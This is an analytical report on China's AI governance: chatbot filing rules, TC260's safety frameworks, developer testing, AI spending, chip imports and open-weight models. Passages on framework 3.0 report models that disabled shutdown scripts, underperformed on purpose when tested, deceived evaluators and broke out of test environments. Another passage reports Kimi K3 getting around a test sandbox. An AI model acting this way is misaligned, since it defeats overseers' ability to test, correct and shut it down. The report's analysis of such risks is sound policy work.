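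The rules have always addressed more than politics. The 2022 rule on algorithms also protects couriers. It followed a public outcry over delivery apps that pushed them to take risks on the road. The 2026 rule on human-like services, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes, deals more with loneliness and children than with dissent. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over when someone talked of suicide. In both cases, regulators were responding to harms people were already complaining about.

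The text on agents comes closest to a rule about control as safety researchers use the term. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as a departure from years of regulation focused on filing, content and data. The text's requirements, which Reuters summarized in The Straits Times, concern an AI system's actions rather than the content it generates. But "operational loss of control" could mean something as mundane as an agent deleting the wrong files. The opening paragraph, in Sinocism's translation, also presents the document as a way to carry out the AI+ programme.

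### Getting a chatbot approved

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public first assesses the model itself. It then sends its local CAC office the results, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials test the model and forward the file to the CAC in Beijing. A company that builds an app on another company's approved model goes through a simpler registration. According to the CAC, 302 generative AI services had completed the full filing by the end of 2024, and more than 600 by November 2025.

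TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, turned the broad duties into numbers. Under requirements it published in February 2024, a company needed at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. (Without the last figure, a company could have met the others with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything.)

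A 2025 national standard, GB/T 45654, now serves the same purpose. It is formally only a recommendation, but a company that wants its filing to succeed has good reason to follow it. Zhang and colleagues count 31 categories of risk in it, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. None involves testing whether a model can deceive its testers, copy itself or guide someone through making a pathogen. TC260 clearly knew of these dangers, because in the 2024 requirements it told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or replicate itself, and to watch for misuse in making malware and biological weapons. But it set no test questions or pass mark for these risks.

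Enforcement has mostly followed the same priorities. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, removing some 960,000 pieces of illegal content and penalizing about 3,700 accounts. The campaign's targets included apps that digitally undress people in photographs, tools that clone voices, and services that had skipped the required filing.

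The regulators themselves think the testing is inadequate. In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, gave state television a list of gaps. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the newest safety framework, reproduces it. Wang wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails. He did not ask for tests of what a model could do if its guardrails failed.

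### The safety framework, 2024 to 2026

The catastrophic risks appear in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued as guidance every September since 2024. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the latest version a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising companies.

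| Version | On loss of control | Other main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | A future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power | Division of risks into inherent, application and derivative |
| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Weapons knowledge, open-weight models, jobs, grading of risks |
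| 3.0, September 2026 | Some models have already resisted shutdown and misled testers | Agents, robots, AI systems that launch cyberattacks on their own |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 of the framework to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures covering the stages of an AI system's life. Sheehan and Singer (2025) give the fullest account of the second version in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Its drafters warned that extremists might use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep such knowledge out of training data. They also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control, and said that humans should keep the final decision.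 Sheehan and Singer regard this as a real attempt to think ahead about very large risks. But they note that the drafters listed nearly thirty risks without showing how the Party would rank them, and they expect control of political content to remain the main driver of binding rules.

The framework seems to be written mainly for Chinese readers, although TC260 supplies an English translation and cites Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which suggests a diplomatic purpose. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released version 2.0 during China's domestic Cybersecurity Week, not at the United Nations a week later, and that the first version had already led to Chinese standards. Version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, but September was the usual time for a new version. These are reasons to treat the framework as better evidence of what Chinese experts think than a speech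 to foreign delegates would be.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. China's standards for labelling AI-made content support this expectation. TC260 drafted a list of the standards it needed four months after version 1.0 of the framework came out, and some labelling standards were in force within another nine months. But labelling took priority over loss of control, which had been in the framework just as long. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that regulators require tests for catastrophic risk.

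### Version 3.0 up close

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September. According to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters came from research bodies, companies and the CAC's data and technology centre.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has already shown (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimize on their own and recursively improve themselves. It adds that people need to be alert to whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Some English accounts say "may show", but the Chinese text states the trend as a fact and leaves open only where it leads. The passage closely resembles the argument about an intelligence explosion that *Qiushi* printed two months later. But it comes last in a paragraph about AI assistants, smartphones and cyberattacks,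 after the words "looking further ahead". TC260 evidently considers the trend important, but not the next problem it has to deal with.

Their fifth principle is "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". They single out loss of control over agents' behaviour as a "prominent risk" and call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. Xi had called for the same things in July, so his speech and this passage are not independent evidence. But the technical committee had already used the phrase "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) in version 2.0, ten months before Xi used it in Shanghai.

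The drafters also help explain what Xi might have meant by AI's "inherent" risks. Under that heading they list ordinary faults, such as invented facts and biased data, but also models that break rules to finish a task, take system permissions without authorization, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports: models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that did worse on purpose once they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The drafters say such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable. This supports Arcesati's suggestion that "inherent risks" can include dangerous flaws in the models themselves. The drafters still place the broader scenario of AI escaping human control under "derivative" risks.

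The same list of inherent risks includes foreign export controls. The drafters complain of "individual countries" that use monopolies and sanctions to cut others off from chips and software. A chip shortage is a matter of *anquan* in the sense of security, but it is unrelated to safety problems such as a model lying to its testers. Counting the framework's entries to measure Chinese concern about AI safety would therefore combine the two kinds of risk.

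Version 3.0 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence gives development and *anquan* equal weight and makes preventing risks the "starting point" and end point. Taken literally, these don't fit together well. They are probably not a considered ranking, because the clause was already in the 2024 version and Party documents have routinely called development the "first priority" since the early 2000s. The rest of the text is more informative. The drafters want regulators to tolerate errors in new technology and test it in controlled "sandboxes", but they want prompt action on risks to the public, national security and human survival. On catastrophic risks in particular, they propose to "actively study" norms that everyone could accept, which creates little obligation for anyone.

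TC260 grades an AI system's risk by what the system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, with stronger measures for higher grades. This is sensible for most products, since a flaw in a hospital system matters more than one in a game, but it suits loss of control less well. A very capable model that a few dozen engineers use inside a laboratory would score low for its number of users and perhaps for its purpose, so its grade would depend almost entirely on how much weight a regulator gave to intelligence.

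An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading. In the main text, the drafters sort agents' risks into misuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, hijacked tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. TC260 had already published a 90-page report identifying 11 threats from agents. AI Safety in China says the report mainly covers near-term problems such as data leaks, but also limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In July the committee followed the report with practical guidance on deploying agents and eventually switching them off, listed in USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Most of these precautions are ordinary computer security, but some would also help against a more dangerous system, because an agent with few permissions has fewer ways to cause harm,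 whatever its goals are.

### What developers test and publish

One survey found that three of thirteen Chinese developers publish results on catastrophic risks. Others may run tests without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published what it found. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that publishes no results has found nothing worrying, found something worrying or never tested.

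Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, though such pledges are easy to make unless someone checks that companies keep them. Five more firms signed an updated version in July 2025. The original commitments came seven months after an international set agreed in Seoul, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a way to get companies to define red lines for dangerous capabilities.

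Researchers have done much of the checking in China. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt development or release. Concordia also runs a platform, introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, that tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, tested 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two as high-risk. It measured, among other things, how often a non-professional could get a model to produce a complete cyberattack program. So China has people who know how to run such tests, including some at an institute affiliated with the government.

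Developers outside China also do too little about safety. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, calls inadequate safety a global problem rather than a regional one. Mistral, a French company, scored lowest, even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws. Limited disclosure by Chinese developers is therefore weak evidence that they, let alone Chinese leaders, understand the risks less well than others do.

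There is no publicly known case of Chinese regulators stopping a model's release because of what it could do, rather than what it might say or whether its maker had filed the required papers. The closest is a Reuters report, cited in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, that Beijing was considering restrictions on models with advanced capabilities in July 2026. Some companies have become more careful. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) report in their newsletter on Chinese AI safety that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, has curbed the model's use for cyberattacks and that ByteDance has set up a new safety department. But in August the British AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 had got around its test sandbox, and China's filing requirements include no check for that.

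Until recently Chinese models were well behind the frontier, so regulators may have had nothing dangerous to block. That explanation becomes less plausible with each new generation of models.

### Does regulating AI show an understanding of it?

China's binding rules for chatbots are quite similar to what a government would have written if it had spent twenty years policing the internet and had never heard of superintelligence. They therefore don't support the argument, sometimes made by admirers of China's rules, that a government which regulates AI so much must understand its dangers. Censorship explains who must file, what the test questions cover and much of what the CAC punishes, but it doesn't explain why TC260 included deceptive models and recursive self-improvement in its framework, since neither has much to do with what citizens read.

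The CAC's interest in its own authority explains some of the rest. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has issued few new binding rules since its measures on generative AI and uses TC260's annual framework to keep its influence. But an ambitious ministry would presumably want the power to test and stop dangerous models, and the CAC has not publicly taken that power. Competition with other ministries may have kept the CAC from taking it, in which case the framework shows what the CAC could publish on its own.

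The possibility that China is copying other countries is harder to dismiss. Chinese drafters follow foreign research closely, and several of the incidents in version 3.0 resemble ones that Western laboratories and evaluators had reported. The companies' commitments also look like the Seoul commitments. But China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis came before most foreign equivalents, and the drafters have been selective about what they borrowed. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and New York has passed a similar law. If Chinese regulators were simply copying, they would probably have copied this requirement too. They could also still understand the ideas they did borrow.

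Sheehan and Singer's explanation is that experts' worries are entering policy, and the order of events supports it. In earlier work, Sheehan saw the first hint of concern about the most advanced systems in ethical norms that a committee advising the science ministry issued in September 2021. Those norms called for AI to remain "always under human control", the words Xi used in Shanghai almost five years later. The experts had the idea first, and it then appeared in increasingly authoritative texts.

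All four explanations can be partly true, because they explain different parts of the record. The record doesn't show how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is. Zhang and colleagues find some evidence that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes in the national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That reading may be too strong, because an official could have added AI to the plan with something like a hacked chatbot in mind. The same list includes network data security, where most incidents are not catastrophes, and when TC260 wrote detailed guidance on AI emergencies, it took its ten types of incident from an existing cybersecurity standard.

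China has binding rules for present AI harms and expert guidance for future ones. This is roughly what its leaders would do if they believed that loss of control was possible but distant. The same rules could also have resulted if they had never thought about loss of control and had let a technical committee write what it liked.

### What a binding test for dangerous capabilities would add

Zhang and colleagues want China to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers of the most advanced models adopt "frontier safety policies". A developer would announce in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and how it will respond. For example, it might measure how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, and commit to withholding the model if it scores above a certain level. Developers would commit early because it is hard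 to make this decision well once the product is finished and investors are impatient for its release.

China already has much of what it would need to test models for dangerous capabilities. Companies assess their models before release, regulators set numerical pass marks, and TC260 could add a category on dangerous capabilities to the 31 it has. The tests themselves would be more difficult, because a content test counts bad answers to a set of questions, whereas a capability test has to find out the most a model can do when someone is really trying. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes 23 private hacking challenges that Anthropic built with a specialist firm. The European Union's code for the most powerful models, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), generally calls for independent evaluators and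 gives them access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for companies to meet binding duties under European law.

Outsiders would learn far more about Chinese thinking from a rule like this than from a fourth version of the framework, because a desire for censorship could not explain it. China may soon have an opportunity to adopt one. A Foreign Ministry official said in August that the country was speeding up research on broader AI legislation, and Chinese experts have drafted laws of their own. A final text with thresholds and consequences would be much stronger evidence that China takes these risks seriously than one that only asked companies to attach importance to risk.

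A model might pass even a strict test by recognizing it and hiding its abilities, as version 3.0 reports that some models do. The rule would also have to drop the exemption for models that companies don't offer to the public. Otherwise, a developer would never have to test a model it used only to help build the next one.

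## What do spending, chips and open models show about the stakes Beijing sees?

China's AI rules mainly show which harms its officials worry about. The government's use of money and chips is better evidence of what its leaders hope to gain from AI and how soon they expect it. Specialists disagree about how to interpret that evidence. Some think Beijing wants to spread AI through factories, hospitals and offices, which economists call diffusion, and isn't racing to build AGI. Others think AGI has become central to Chinese policy.

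### The same documents, read two ways

Kyle Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) makes the fullest case for diffusion. Chan finds it puzzling that Beijing and Washington agree on the importance of AI while only Washington talks about a race to AGI. Will Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had already reached much the same view. So had ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025), a debate between an imaginary Believer and an imaginary Skeptic that the Skeptic wins. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the opposing case.

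The two sides cite many of the same documents.

| Document | Diffusion reading | AGI reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | One passing mention of general AI | General AI is a core research target |
| Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | Xi stressed applications and left out AGI | Xi told colleagues to seize the initiative and win the advantage |
| AI+ plan, August 2025 | No reference to AGI | Targets for AI agents are targets linked to AGI |

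The diffusion side has the stronger argument. The Jamestown reading of AI+ works only if AI agents count as "AGI-adjacent", and an agent that books train tickets is far from AGI. The Jamestown article also treats a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty as a sign of what the Party-state thinks. Many Chinese founders talk this way, and Chan quotes several, but he treats the gap between them and the politicians as something that needs explaining.

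The institutions on the Jamestown Foundation's list are harder to dismiss. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which aims to build agents with core human mental abilities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai announced an AGI research programme in April 2025. Chan counts such institutes as evidence against a secret sprint, since a government that wanted to hide its interest in AGI would be unlikely to use the term in their names. Some official projects are also tiny. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that when the industry ministry made "AGI" a funding priority, the projects aimed at data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

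The five-year plan of March 2026 offers newer evidence that Beijing is interested in AGI. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the planners want to "explore" paths to 通用人工智能, and that their next sentence uses a different term for the general-purpose large models they want to promote. If the first term meant only a versatile chatbot, they would have listed nearly the same thing twice. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and the plan's wording supports her. It speaks only of exploring paths to AGI, while for semiconductors it calls for "extraordinary measures", a phrase Kyle Chan cited to a committee of the US Congress in April (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

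China's leaders could also expect AGI and still see no reason to race. According to Chan, people in China seem to assume that if Americans build AGI first, Chinese companies will soon catch up, as they did with the internet and electric cars. Tencent's chief AI scientist said roughly this in public in early 2026. Leaders who believe this wouldn't spend much to be first, even if they expected AGI soon. So evidence that Beijing isn't racing could mean that its leaders don't expect AGI soon, or that they think it matters little who builds it first.

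### What AI+ asks for

The government's main statement of what it wants from AI is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which it sent to every province and ministry in August 2025. It wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

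The percentages are less exact than they sound, because the State Council did not say how to measure them. It applied them to devices and agents, though commentators sometimes describe them as the share of the economy that will use AI. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and watches, so ordinary purchases could account for much of the 70 percent. Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (2025), explains that such numbers signal Beijing's priorities, and that officials and companies everywhere respond with projects that might win them promotion or subsidies. After the 2017 plan, a single development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI* (2026), also treats the targets as aspirations.

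The State Council's plan gives little space to the most advanced models. In one paragraph, the State Council asks for basic theory, new model designs, cheaper training and better ways of measuring what models can do. In the English translation, that paragraph is shorter than the one on farming. Another paragraph covers chips and very large computing clusters. Sheehan thinks the emphasis on applications probably reflects the Party's real priority, because a plan like this directs scarce money, chips, talent and official energy. He can't rule out that the public plan is meant to hide an AGI programme.

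The AI+ plan's audience, however, is enough to explain its emphasis on adoption, even if Beijing is not hiding other aims. The plan is an instruction to provinces and ministries, and a provincial governor can put AI into hospitals but cannot train a frontier model. A leadership that badly wanted AGI would probably send its governors much the same document and deal with the laboratories separately. AI+ is therefore good evidence that Beijing wants AI used widely, but weaker evidence about what else it wants.

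The plan's treatment of jobs may be a better clue to what its drafters expected. Sheehan knows of no higher-ranking document that deals directly with unemployment caused by AI, but the plan gives the subject only one sentence, about assessing the risks and steering innovation towards fields that create work. If its drafters had expected machines to match people at most intellectual work by 2035, when the plan ends, they would probably have written more, though governments don't usually announce mass unemployment in advance.

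### The money

The sums that China's government and companies are putting into AI are large, but the American ones are much larger.

| Who | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion planned for 2026, as of April | Mainly AI computing |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years from 2025 | Cloud and AI hardware |
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years | The whole AI industry, plus robotics, new materials and other fields |
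| National venture capital guidance fund | $138 billion | Start-ups in several fields, including robotics |
| Central government chip subsidies | Up to 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion), reportedly planned | Chipmaking |
| National AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | AI companies |

Alibaba's plan works out at about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies average more than $160 billion each, about nine times as much. State money doesn't close the gap. The Bank of China's programme averages $28 billion a year, and that includes loans, leasing and insurance as well as investment. The effect is visible in Guizhou, a southwestern province that Beijing has made a national computing hub. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) estimates that all the province's AI computing equals about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That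 is a quarter of what Elon Musk's company xAI has at one site in Memphis.

Much of the spending gap has causes other than what Beijing believes about AGI. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Sheehan blames a weak economy and years of erratic policy towards technology companies, after which investors stopped trusting the government's enthusiasms. Chinese companies also cannot spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that Washington forbids Nvidia to sell them. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that they would build the clusters if they had the chips.

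The Skeptic's reply is better than the spending totals because it takes the shortage as given. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered among small data centres, many of them half idle. Anyone in power who expected AGI soon had a reason to gather them up, and nobody did. (In practice, chips of different makes don't combine easily, and many of these may have been too weak for training large models.)

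Beijing's reported chip subsidies are about eight times the size of its national AI fund. It may think computing power is what holds Chinese AI back, but it may equally want secure chip supplies for phones, cars and weapons. Chan calls the chip effort "Manhattan Project-like", a term he does not use for China's AI models. The effort is also slow. China lacks the machines that print the finest circuits. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of conversations at the Shanghai conference in July, says Chinese contacts told Alvin Wang Graylin that usable domestic machines were about five years off. Someone who expected AGI in two years would not expect such machines to help much, but might still pay for them if there were nothing better to buy.

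In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province really had to build up AI, computing power and electric cars. His question is weak evidence of how he sees AI. He might want provinces to stop copying one another because he sees AI as just another industry with overcapacity, or because he wants to concentrate scarce chips in a few places.

### Turning down American chips

By early 2026, the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is powerful but belongs to an older line than Nvidia's best chips. Beijing then restricted imports of the H200.

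In early July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Ramish Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) reported that this was less than half of what companies had asked for. A week later, shipments were still negligible, according to Levi Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August. Luke James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. In practice this meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have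 the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (2026).

By November, 600,000 H200s were reportedly stuck in Hong Kong while Beijing pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. The blog post *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong* (Alex Mark, 2026) takes this figure from a Reuters report that relied on unnamed sources, so the figure may be wrong. If it is right, the number of idle chips is more than twelve times the estimate for all of Guizhou.

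This episode is better evidence of Beijing's beliefs than the spending totals are, because Washington had loosened the constraint on chip supply and Beijing kept much of it in place. Chan had made this one of his tests, arguing that a government sprinting towards AGI would have let in as many H200s as it could get. On this view, Beijing restricted them because it thinks it has time.

Beijing may instead be confident in Chinese chips. Domestic makers took about 41 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest chip in 2026. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best. But the people deciding on imports may hear more from Huawei than from its customers, and mistaken confidence would lead them to the same decision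 as justified confidence.

The third explanation is that Beijing fears dependence, with good reason. Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, then Huawei, and then cut the whole country off from the best AI chips. Every H200 sold in China also takes an order away from a Chinese maker. Arcesati describes the resulting policy as a controlled mix, with foreign chips for the most demanding work while Huawei catches up.

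Chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working after an embargo began, so fear of an embargo alone doesn't justify refusing them. A leadership that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought it would decide the contest with America, should have been stockpiling chips while Nvidia was selling them, even if that hurt Huawei's sales. Refusing chips for fear of dependence makes more sense for a government preparing for ten or twenty years of rivalry. So the second and third explanations also suggest fairly long timelines, or at least a belief that the next few years won't be decisive. The exception is suspicion of the chips themselves. Officials have raised cybersecurity concerns, and leaders who thought American chips contained hidden back doors might refuse them however soon they expected AGI.

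The refusal also hurts China's AI companies less than it seems to. According to Graylin and colleagues, the leading ones still train their best models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, accessed through partners abroad. Keeping out H200s deprives them of the second-best option. Their access abroad may be shrinking. Efosa Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that in November Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. If Chinese companies lose that access and Beijing still leaves the H200s in Hong Kong, the case that it expects no early breakthrough will be much stronger.

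The partial opening in July, however, suggests that someone in the government cares enough about training advanced models to displease domestic chipmakers slightly. DeepSeek was on the list of approved buyers, and analysts told Coco Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

The chip decisions are moderate evidence that whoever made them did not expect AGI to be decisive in the next two or three years. They provide little evidence of what the same people expect by 2035. It is also unclear how senior the decision-makers were, since an industry regulator trying to protect chipmakers would have wanted the same restrictions.

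### Free models and guarded know-how

Another of Chan's tests is whether Beijing pushes companies to keep their best models closed, as he argues it would if it were racing. Instead, he says, it has encouraged them to publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download them. In July 2026 Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, a model strong enough to cause an argument in Washington. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop releasing models this way. Kristy Loke, in the same collection, thinks that by putting openness at the centre of its strategy, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

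A company that is behind, however, loses little by giving a model away. The leading companies learn little from it, and the follower gains users it could not otherwise win. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons, because customers at home pay little for text services and most of the growth is abroad. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to officials, sees openness as a way to deny American companies a monopoly. In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), he compares it to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. He doubts that the "singularity" Americans hope for will ever come, but everything he says about open models would also be good advice to a government that expected it and was losing. Local officials treat openness as one of several useful things. Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays companies 1 million yuan for making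 a model open and 5 million for a product that factories can use.

The closer Chinese models get to the frontier, the more an open release reveals about the stakes Beijing sees. Nobody can recall a model's parameters once others have downloaded them. Beijing could not produce a million Blackwell chips by decree, but it could certainly have told Moonshot not to release K3's parameters. Its decision not to do so is fairly good evidence that, in July, officials did not think national power depended on that model.

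Chinese authorities had spent the previous month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) links the talks to worry about American models such as Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted in April because it was so good at hacking.

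In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes how an account affiliated with the state broadcaster then offered reassurance. The account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad, and that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Beijing wanted to supervise the transfer of the technology itself, including its installation on foreign servers.

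The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States. The authorities feared that the travelers would reveal secrets or that the US would detain them.

In July Graylin saw three ways to reconcile the talk of restrictions with what the laboratories had told him. The companies might not have heard yet, the government might be divided, or the restrictions might be narrower than a ban on open models. The October proposal best fits the third explanation. It exempts access through a website, which foreigners could also use to do something dangerous with a Chinese model, so the drafters were probably worried mainly about losing know-how.

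Beijing would want to keep valuable industrial technology at home even if AI were only as important as batteries, so guarding know-how is not by itself evidence that it is thinking about AGI. Still, the 2026 measures are a change. In February, Chan wrote that Beijing was heavily promoting open models and that nothing suggested a shift. Eight months later, companies were registering before they released open models. If the reported connection with Mythos is accurate, officials had noticed that the strongest models were becoming different in kind from ordinary applications such as translation.

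### Who gets the chips?

Chan proposed his three tests in February 2026 and said a sudden change in any of them would be worth noticing. Two have since changed, though neither completely.

| Sign of a race to AGI | February 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing to import H200s | Cautious limits | Some purchases allowed, then pressure to buy Chinese |
| Taking central control of computing power | No sign of it | No public sign of it |
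| Closing the best models | Strong support for open release | Open release continues, with registration and proposed export controls |

The middle row is the most informative because China's leaders have far more say over who uses the country's computing power than over how much there is. The total depends largely on Washington and on the output of Chinese factories, so it is a poor guide to what the leaders believe. Who gets the computing power, and who goes without, is better evidence of their priorities.

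Beijing could order Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to hand over a large part of their data centres to a single laboratory for a year, to train one model. The companies would then lose customers, AI+ services would slow down across the country, and several ministries would miss their targets. Leaders who saw AI as a useful general technology, like electricity, would have almost no reason to accept these losses. Leaders who expected AGI soon, and thought it mattered greatly who had it, might well accept them. A chip shortage would not prevent the transfer and would make it more urgent. ChinaTalk also lists radical centralization of resources, together with a change of tone in public, as a sign that leaders hold this view.

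China's policies spread computing power around. The national computing network, a long-term project to make scattered resources more useful, connects demand in coastal cities to data centres in the west. Cities compete to offer generous vouchers, which typically cover between 30 and 60 percent of a company's bill for rented computing. Kendra Schaefer, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), finds that American export controls have pushed planners to get more out of the hardware China already has.

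Beijing may soon face a more revealing choice over who gets Huawei's new Atlas 950 systems. Each system links up to 8,192 chips so that they work like one very large computer, and Huawei scheduled the full version for the last quarter of 2026. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects the first users to be Huawei, state-backed cloud companies, telecommunications operators and state enterprises. He also expects the government to help decide who gets the country's output of advanced chips. If most of the early systems went instead to DeepSeek, in which the state now owns a stake, that would be the closest yet to the transfer described above.

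Even then, outsiders would need to know what the machines were for, because codebreakers and weapons designers also want large computers. The absence of a transfer doesn't prove much either. The American government has not pooled its companies' chips, and plenty of people in Washington expect AGI. Chinese leaders might expect it too, and think that several competing laboratories would get there faster than one. The companies also may not need a decision from Beijing to pursue AGI. Qian notes that MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. American laboratories would call that a step towards AI that improves itself, but MiniMax did not describe it that way.

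The test could also miss an effort to build AGI because many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, not from ever larger language models. On that theory, computing power matters less, and the robots, sensors and factories that AI+ promotes are steps towards AGI. A CSET study of Wuhan presents the city's efforts to expose AI to real-world problems as support for China's progress towards general AI. If the leaders have accepted the theory, pursuing AGI would look nearly the same from outside as pursuing diffusion, and neither policy would lead to a large transfer of chips.

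Qian doubts that they have. She thinks the state probably supports robots because of the falling birth rate and the shrinking workforce. Spending could show whether she is right. Local governments already pay for training centres where hundreds of robots practise real tasks, and a manufacturer short of workers could obviously use the results. A shortage of workers would be a much less plausible reason for large, lasting support for robots that no factory or nursing home would buy, built only to find out how far a machine can learn by itself.

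## What do China's diplomacy and military conduct add?

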